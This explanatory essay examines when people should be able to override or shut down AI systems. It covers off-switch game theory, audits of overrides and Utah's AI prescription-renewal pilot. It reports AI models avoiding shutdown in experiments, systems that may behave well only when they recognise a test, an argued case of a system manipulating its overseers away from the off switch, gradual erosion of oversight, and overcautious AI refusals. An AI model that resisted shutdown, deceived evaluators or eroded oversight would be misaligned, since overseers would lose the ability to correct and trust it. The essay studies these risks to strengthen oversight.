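Neth also distinguishes deferring to people from learning from them. A system can consult people without letting them override its decision. For example, with a 2 percent chance of a misleading answer, Rob would lose nothing by listening to Alice, but would book the hotel whatever she said.

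The incentive to wait may also fade as a system learns. In the original game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. If it confidently reached the wrong conclusion, people would have difficulty stopping it.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programming error in a system's model of human values can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey therefore argues for shutdown mechanisms that rely on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified part of the system works correctly. The cutout switches on the 737 MAX, for example, stopped the automatic trim whatever MCAS had calculated.

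### What obedience costs

In the off-switch game, the person can only allow an action or stop it. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order at each step and may follow it or do something else. A robot that always obeys does exactly as well as the orders it gets, but one that infers the person's preferences from past orders can do better, because it can recognise an order that conflicts with what the person wants. If its model of the person is right, its expected results are never worse than an obedient robot's, and they are better if the person sometimes gives bad orders.

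The robot has more to gain in the long run from disobeying a more erratic person, but it learns more slowly because that person's orders reveal less. As it learns, it disobeys more often, until it follows only the orders that are right.

This advantage can turn into a loss if the model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a hospital's scheduling system accounts for cost and waiting times, but not for whether patients keep the same nurse. When a manager gives up some efficiency to keep a patient with a familiar nurse, the system classifies the order as a mistake. If it corrects 20 real mistakes but also overrules 30 such sensible orders, the hospital ends up with ten fewer good decisions than if the system had always obeyed. This is the reverse of Meehl's worry that people would override a formula without good reason.

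In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience and still did better than one that always obeyed. The researchers also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys the first ten orders regardless, then keeps obeying if its model can't explain them. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. The simulated people had fixed preferences and made random errors, so the results don't show how often a real system would misjudge a real manager.

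### When the system has private information

A more capable system may also have facts that the person lacks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that helps someone delete files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

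| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell whether the code is legacy or modern. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so the person allows it only on version 2.0, and the average result over all four cases is 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer from a request that the code is modern, so they allow it on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0. The average result rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4.

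So a system that shares the person's goals may sometimes do better by not asking, even if the person is perfectly rational. But the assistant could do better still by telling the person which code it has. The person would then run the code only in the two good cases, for an average of 2. Acting without asking has an advantage here because the assistant can't explain what it knows.

Garber and colleagues prove that if one party knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can make the decision alone without any loss. When neither party does, more information has less predictable effects. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, telling the person the exact version makes the assistant ask less often, but the average result improves. Giving reviewers more information can therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't give them more decisions to make.

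Asking also fails if the person doesn't understand what a request means. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), Tong describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf is about to collapse. Retrieving an item is worth +430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a problem, so would approve the retrieval for an expected value of about +49. Because the robot expects approval and asking carries a penalty, it goes ahead without asking, and the shelf will probably collapse.

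If the robot and the operator both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator would know from the request to stop it. A user can't infer a hazard from a request if the agent asks permission for every command. Tong's robot can't cancel the retrieval itself, but a real robot should be able to.

### Skill and shared goals

Most of these models assume that the person and the system share a goal, even if the system is unsure what that goal requires. A good record of accuracy is strong evidence of skill but weaker evidence of a shared goal, because different goals can lead to the same choices in ordinary cases.

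Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a system's goal differs from its users' goal, and that the difference would show in one case in a thousand. After 1,000 cases without a problem, the chance that the goals differ is still about 4 percent. If the difference would show only in a situation that hasn't happened yet, such as an attempt to shut the system down, the chance stays at 10 percent. We could learn far more about the system's skill from the same record, because a system that errs 5 percent of the time has less than a 1 percent chance of getting even 100 cases in a row right.

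Some researchers think that good behaviour in training is almost no evidence of how a system will behave in new situations. Thorstad (2026) examines a 2023 argument for this view by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Krakovna and Kramár assumed that training is equally likely to produce any goal that leads to the best possible behaviour in the training situations. They then constructed new situations in which most of those goals would favour avoiding shutdown, because a system that keeps running has many more ways to earn reward.

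Thorstad objects that training teaches general concepts. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. This seems right, so a good record is some evidence that a system will act well in a new situation, though it should be given less weight the more that situation differs from the ones in the record.

An experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad describes, shows that a skilled system may resist being stopped. Thirteen AI models worked through maths problems and were then told that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. Instructing the models to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 percent or less for the two OpenAI models, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4.

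The models may have resisted because they prioritised the maths task, rather than their own survival. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained exactly how to comply. Either way, the models' maths scores would not have predicted which ones would obey the instruction.

Thorstad argues that an urgent request to stop is itself evidence of danger, so a system that cares about people would comply. The same reasoning underlies the off-switch game, and it depends on the system having roughly the right goal and taking the request seriously.

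Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a system with the right goal could protect human welfare while still making people less and less likely to use its off switch. Few people control the switch, so a goal that adds up everyone's welfare would give little weight to the harm of manipulating them. If ten people oversee a system that serves ten million, they account for a millionth of the total. Clark's argument applies only to a system that treats its goal as settled and sees no chance that oversight will correct the system's mistakes. A system that expected people to catch some of its errors would have a reason to keep the switch working.

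### Narrowing case-level overrides and keeping the off switch

The difference between skill and shared goals suggests treating the two levels of override differently. Whether a case-level override helps depends mainly on who is more likely to be right about that case. If a system improves and its reviewers don't, r(h − m) will eventually turn negative for many kinds of decision, and the organisation should then narrow the right to override those decisions. A system-level override protects against problems that a good record can't rule out, such as a wrong goal or a fault that appears only in new conditions. The people who use it need to recognise that something has gone badly wrong, but they don't need to be better than the system at deciding each case.

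With the reliable system in the table and a reviewer who errs 20 percent of the time, case-by-case review of 1,000 actions loses 1,100 units compared with letting the system act. If there is also a 1 percent chance of a hidden flaw that would destroy a million units of value, and staff would stop the system in time in half of those cases, the power to stop it saves 5,000 units on average. If staff would also shut down a sound system 10 percent of the time and lose all 8,500 units of its value, those false alarms lose about 840 units on average. At these rates, the power is worth keeping unless the chance of a flaw is below about one in 600. The figures are invented, but they show how an off switch can be valuable even if the people who control it are worse than the system at individual decisions.

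The argument for narrowing case-level overrides is weaker if a single action can cause a disaster, because stopping the system afterwards would be too late. It is also weaker if people have information they can't easily give the system, as the car parts merchants did about new products. If an override expresses a value such as mercy, the system's better predictions don't determine who should decide.

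Making a system easy to stop can reduce its performance. Thorstad discusses a method that trains agents to be indifferent to how long they keep running, so they have no reason to resist shutdown. Such an agent would also be indifferent between stopping now with one coin and continuing to collect 100. If it chose at random, it would average about 50, while an ordinary agent would take the 100. Thorstad thinks researchers need better evidence that systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe before accepting such losses.

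### When small decisions add up

The most serious objection to this division is that people can lose control of a system without any single decision looking dangerous. Suppose an AI agent manages a company's software, and each change it makes reduces the staff's chance of being able to shut it down safely to 99.9 percent of what it was before. After 1,000 changes, that chance is only 37 percent of its original value, and the staff may not find out until they try to shut the agent down.

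Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, call this kind of problem "passive loss of control", a term from the International AI Safety Report. It can happen when people trust a system too much or its decisions become too numerous or complex to oversee. They model a series of decisions in which an agent chooses whether to act or ask while a person chooses whether to trust or oversee it. They prove that, under certain conditions on the payoffs, an agent that gains by acting more independently can't make the person worse off.

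Designers would have to create those conditions, though, and the person can override an action only if the agent asks first. The method reduced safety violations in simulated tasks, but a language model played the human overseer, so the test doesn't show how well a tired employee would oversee the agent.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps. An agent could accept correction at every step and still gradually erode oversight, so the paper adds a separate limit on that erosion. It also restricts the agent's power to create other agents, since those might not accept correction.

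To address this objection, the company should give people the final say over any change that affects oversight itself, such as new permissions for the agent, changes to its logs, the creation of other agents or the choice of who can shut it down. This is better than having people review every decision, because a reviewer who looked at the 1,000 software changes one at a time would probably have approved them all, since each was harmless by itself. The company should also practise shutting the system down and running without it. If a drill fails, or takes much longer than the last one, the company has lost some control even if every decision so far has been correct.

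Limiting when staff can override individual decisions can also make the off switch less effective. Staff who no longer decide cases may become worse at recognising when the system is failing, and the organisation loses the record of disagreements that could reveal the failure. Staff can keep such a record by noting what they would have decided in a random sample of cases.

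## Changing override rights as systems improve

A record of disagreements between staff and the AI system is useful only if somebody acts on it. Before seeing the figures, an organisation should decide which results will widen its staff's right to override the system and which will narrow it. Otherwise, managers can explain away any result they dislike.

### Logging and scoring overrides

For each override, the log needs to include the system's recommendation and version, what the person chose, any reason they gave and whether the override took effect. It also needs to include the cases in which people followed the system's recommendation, because those contain the mistakes people missed.

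Experts can then score a random sample of cases. If managers choose the cases instead, they will probably choose those that led to complaints. The experts should see the two options in random order without knowing which came from the system, since their opinion of AI could affect their scores. If they are judging the decision rather than checking it against a known answer, they also shouldn't know what happened to the patient, because a bad outcome can make a sensible decision look careless.

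A hospital may want to score a larger share of the risky overrides, but it must then weight the results to correct for this. Suppose doctors made 100 overrides involving dangerous drugs and 900 others. Experts score all of the first group and find 40 right, then score 90 of the others and find 63 right. Each of those 90 represents ten overrides, so the estimate is 40 + 630 = 670 right out of 1,000, or 67 percent. Pooling the scores without weighting would give 103 out of 190, or 54 percent. The hospital should also look at the dangerous drugs separately, since most of those overrides were wrong.

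### How many overrides to score

When a decision has two options and both kinds of error are equally bad, overrides help if people are right more than half the time. The number of scored overrides needed to distinguish an accuracy of h from one half is

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(h(1 − h))) / (h − 0.5))²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent if overrides are really no better or worse than a coin flip. The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if their accuracy is really h. For an accuracy of 60 percent, the formula gives (0.98 + 0.41)² / 0.01, or about 194 without rounding. Smaller differences take far more data:

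| True override accuracy | Scored overrides needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |

If a wrong override does nine times as much harm as a right one prevents, overrides must be right 90 percent of the time to break even, instead of 50 percent. It takes about 240 scored overrides to distinguish 95 percent accuracy from 90 percent.

A department that scores 194 overrides could adopt these triggers:

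- **111 or more right:** widen the right to override, for instance by no longer requiring a reason.
- **83 or fewer right:** narrow it, for instance by requiring a second person's approval.
- **Anything in between:** keep the present rule.

Managers should also decide in advance how many times they will check the results. If they test the accumulated data five times and act on the first significant result, the chance of changing the rule because of luck rises from 5 percent to about 14 percent.

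When the outcome depends on the decision, scoring may be impossible and the organisation may need to randomise override rights, as the car parts retailer did. Randomising after somebody has asked to override needs fewer cases. Suppose a system is right 90 percent of the time and staff override it in one case in ten. In those cases, staff are right 60 percent of the time and the system 40 percent. Allowing overrides raises overall accuracy only from 90 to 92 percent, and detecting that takes about 3,200 cases with override rights and 3,200 without. If the organisation instead grants a random half of the override requests, it compares 60 percent with 40 and needs fewer than 100 requests in each group. This is safe only for decisions that are easy to reverse.

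### Disasters too rare to appear in a sample

An audit of 194 cases provides little evidence about rare disasters. If disasters happen at a rate of p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So even if none of the 194 cases ended in disaster, the true rate could still be about one in 65.

Auditors can also undervalue overrides that prevent disasters. Suppose people are right in only 40 percent of their overrides, but one override in 1,000 prevents a disaster 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary mistake. Over 1,000 overrides, the ordinary cases do a net harm equal to about 200 ordinary mistakes, while the rare one prevents harm equal to 1,000, so the right to override is well worth keeping. A sample of 194 overrides has only an 18 percent chance of including one that prevents a disaster. An auditor who didn't see one would probably recommend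 narrowing the right.

Regular sampling has the same weakness after a system starts acting alone. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a month, one of which is disastrous, and reviewers check a random 10 percent, they will take ten months on average to find a disastrous one, and the system will have made about ten by then.

The triggers should therefore apply only to decisions whose worst errors are tolerable. For other decisions, the organisation has to look deliberately for disastrous errors, using simulated emergencies, planted errors and reports of near misses. It shouldn't automatically remove human approval from a decision that could kill someone, even if the system has a good record.

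### Why a new version restarts the count

A better system can turn a useful override right into a harmful one even if the staff don't change. Suppose staff override a system 200 times and are right in 120 cases, a net gain of 40 correct decisions. A new version then gets 60 of those 120 cases right, so staff have no reason to override it there. If everything else stays the same, 140 overrides remain, of which 60 are right and 80 are wrong, a net loss of 20 correct decisions.

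A new version can also be worse in some cases, or fail in ways that staff haven't learned to recognise. Either way, override accuracy under the old version is no longer a reliable guide. A department that scores ten overrides a week needs more than four months to score 194, so if the supplier updates the system every three months, it will change before the audit ends.

Running the new version on the logged cases can save some of this work. Where both versions give the same answer, the earlier scores still show whether it was right. Where they differ, experts can score the new answer first. But old cases can't show how staff will react to the new version, so the organisation should keep the more cautious rule until it has enough new overrides. Its contract should also require the supplier to announce every update.

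### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah has tried to give an AI system more independence in stages. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI service from the company Doctronic. The service covers about 190 drugs and charges $4, according to *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a post on the physician Azra Bihorac's blog, Nonalgorithmic. The AI checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects and other drugs, and then recommends a renewal or refers the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

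The company and the state signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025. It set out three phases:

| Phase | Which renewals physicians review | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All of them, for the first 250 patients | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | All of them, for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
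| 3 | A sample of 5 to 10 percent each month | Afterwards |

In the first phase, the AI only recommends renewals, and a physician can stop any of them. From the second phase on, the AI issues renewals itself, and a reviewing physician can only try to correct a mistake after the prescription has gone out. Pharmacists can still refer any AI renewal to a Doctronic physician, and patients can ask for a physician at any point.

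Fortune (2026) reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category, but the signed agreement required only 250 patients overall. That was a weak test for so many drugs, because most of those patients might have needed the same few. Utah has since adopted the stricter rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now needs 250 filled prescriptions, and the office must still approve the move to phase two. The state also removed butalbital, used for headaches, and flecainide, used for irregular heartbeats, from the list.

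*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, published by Fierce Healthcare, reports that the pilot was still in phase one after seven months. The company received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to Nonalgorithmic, which used data published by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER. If the state counts those completed renewals, at most two medication groups can have reached 250 renewals by the end of September.

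In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first physician reviewer agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first physician didn't approve a renewal, a second one reviewed it. In 97 percent of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

The review method behind the 97 percent figure favored the AI. The second physician saw only the renewals that the first had not approved, so this review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If the first physician wrongly approved a renewal, nobody checked it again. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and relied on information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, they might not have noticed the gap. Researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, point out that public documents don't show whether the AI can see blood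 tests or doctors' notes. Some drugs on the list, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, require blood tests for safe use.

Doctronic reports no adverse events. In an early update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy noted that the company had rated none of the disagreements between its AI and physicians above "minor-to-moderate risk". By September, however, both reviewing physicians had disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals with safety concerns. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's results for the state.

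Physicians also judged that 31 percent of the AI's refusals to renew were overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That might help patients who now have to wait, but it could also let through more unsafe renewals. The original agreement provides for regular updates but has no clause that restarts the count of 250 after an update.

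### Deciding in advance what counts as a pass

Doctronic's original contract lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but doesn't set a pass mark. Utah did set pass marks for Legion Health, another company that renews prescriptions with AI. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. Neither Doctronic's 91 percent nor its 97 percent would have met the first of these marks, although the two companies may not count agreement in the same way.

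Legion's first test allows at most four disagreements in 250 cases. An AI with a true agreement rate of 99 percent would pass about 89 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 97 percent about 13 percent of the time. The test measures overall agreement reasonably well, but a dangerous disagreement counts the same as a trivial one.

In Utah's newer pilots, where AI can diagnose and treat a few conditions such as mild acne, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has triggers for both extending and narrowing the AI's independence. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. To advance, a company needs at least 95 percent agreement and no missed "hard stops", which are conditions such as pregnancy that require the AI to block the case or refer it to a physician. A severe adverse event automatically brings back full physician review.

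Without such a trigger, people have to argue about each problem as it arises. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot, which they had learned about only after it began. State officials refused, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (2026) that the pilot was safe because a physician still reviewed every renewal. That argument was fair in phase one, but it won't apply to any medication group that reaches phase two.

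### When the system is better than its judges

Utah measures the AI by its agreement with physicians, which makes sense only if the physicians are usually right when the two disagree. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) shows what can happen when the human experts are wrong instead. It tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a checkable answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. Several of its answers were first counted as mistakes, but the errors were in the human solutions.

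*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes a larger scoring failure. Experts examined 100 questions from PHYBench, a physics benchmark. Its automatic grader had rejected the AI's answers to 56 of them, even after up to five attempts. The AI was at fault in only three of the 56. In 40 the grader had rejected a correct answer, and in 13 the benchmark contained an error. After the experts removed those 13 questions and regraded the rest, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 26.5 to 90.2 percent. A crude grader, rather than human physicists, caused most of this failure, but an organisation that trusted the first score would have badly underestimated the system.

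Suppose a system is right about 98 percent of yes-or-no cases and the experts who score it are right about 95 percent, with independent errors. In 1,000 cases, the system and the experts will disagree about 68 times, and the system will be right in 49 of those. An audit that assumes the experts are always right will count all 68 as the system's mistakes, and would give even a perfect system a score of only 95 percent.

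Audits of overrides can go wrong in the same way, because experts may share the staff's blind spots. Suppose staff make 100 overrides and only 30 are correct. If the experts make the same mistake as the staff in half of the other 70, they will score 65 overrides as correct. The organisation will then widen the staff's override rights when it should have narrowed them.

The best way to settle a disagreement between an expert and the system is to use evidence that doesn't depend on expert opinion, such as a later biopsy result or whether a loan was repaid. Where there is no such evidence, experts can reconsider each disagreement after reading the arguments for both options, without knowing which is the system's. This works well in physics, where a sceptical expert can redo the calculation. It is riskier where the expert can't check the argument, because a capable system may produce a persuasive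 argument for a wrong answer.

### When the system may know it is in a test

A good test result is also weaker evidence if the system can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI systems for safety, warns that a system that can deceive people and recognise evaluations might behave well during them and differently afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

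Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a system would misbehave when it thinks nobody is checking, and that such a system fails half of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests. Passing ten tests reduces that chance to about 0.01 percent if the system never recognises a test, but only to about 8 percent if it recognises 96 percent of them and behaves well in those.

This reading of the 96 percent figure is pessimistic, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may not be sure, and may behave the same either way. But the more often a system suspects a test, the less its good behaviour in tests should count towards giving it more independence. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's internal workings, so that they can look for suspicions the model doesn't express. An organisation that only uses the system can rely more on random samples of the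 system's ordinary work, where an audited case looks the same as any other.

### What AI companies tell their models

Developers also make rules for how their models should respond when people try to correct or stop them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model not to undermine appropriate human oversight, and to give this priority even over its broader ethical views during the current period of AI development. Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape monitoring to avoid correction or shutdown. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it.

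Anthropic's constitution gives Claude some freedom in individual tasks while protecting people's power to stop Claude. Anthropic says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases, but it doesn't specify what measured results would justify doing so. Outsiders could more easily check whether Anthropic is keeping that promise if it set pass marks, as Utah did for Legion.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its rules for model behaviour around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Faithfulness is the foundation. A model should serve what people value, within limits set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest signal of what they value. OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgement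 in situations their instructions don't cover.

A model that judges when to depart from instructions has the same weakness as the robots in the simulations by Milli and colleagues. If it has missed something the user cares about, it may treat a sensible instruction as a mistake. Users can recover from this more easily if the model tells them when it departs from an instruction.

### The 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

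In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much control people should give up as AI improves. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, for the news site Axios, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Without naming Anthropic, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned against a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned against a loss of "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026).

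Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as writing that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should not give up its legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with Amodei. Axios stood by its report, which had cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. The Straits Times notes that Amodei's reply did not address those remarks.

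Amodei opposes letting AI govern society, but he thinks giving it more independence in particular tasks is clearly desirable in many cases and would save many lives. His examples in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) are driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish.

The distinction helps in choosing an override rule. Renewing a prescription is a task, and Utah can use an audit to help decide whether an AI does it safely enough. How much risk patients should bear in exchange for faster renewals is a political question, and being accurate doesn't entitle the AI to answer it. The leaders in this dispute could all accept this and still disagree about how many tasks people should hand over.

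Some tasks affect people's control over AI itself, which makes the line harder to draw. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code in September and that this speeds up work on the next model. Writing code is one of Amodei's examples of a task, but code that trains or monitors a future model can affect whether people can override that model. Amodei said it may make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems on its own.
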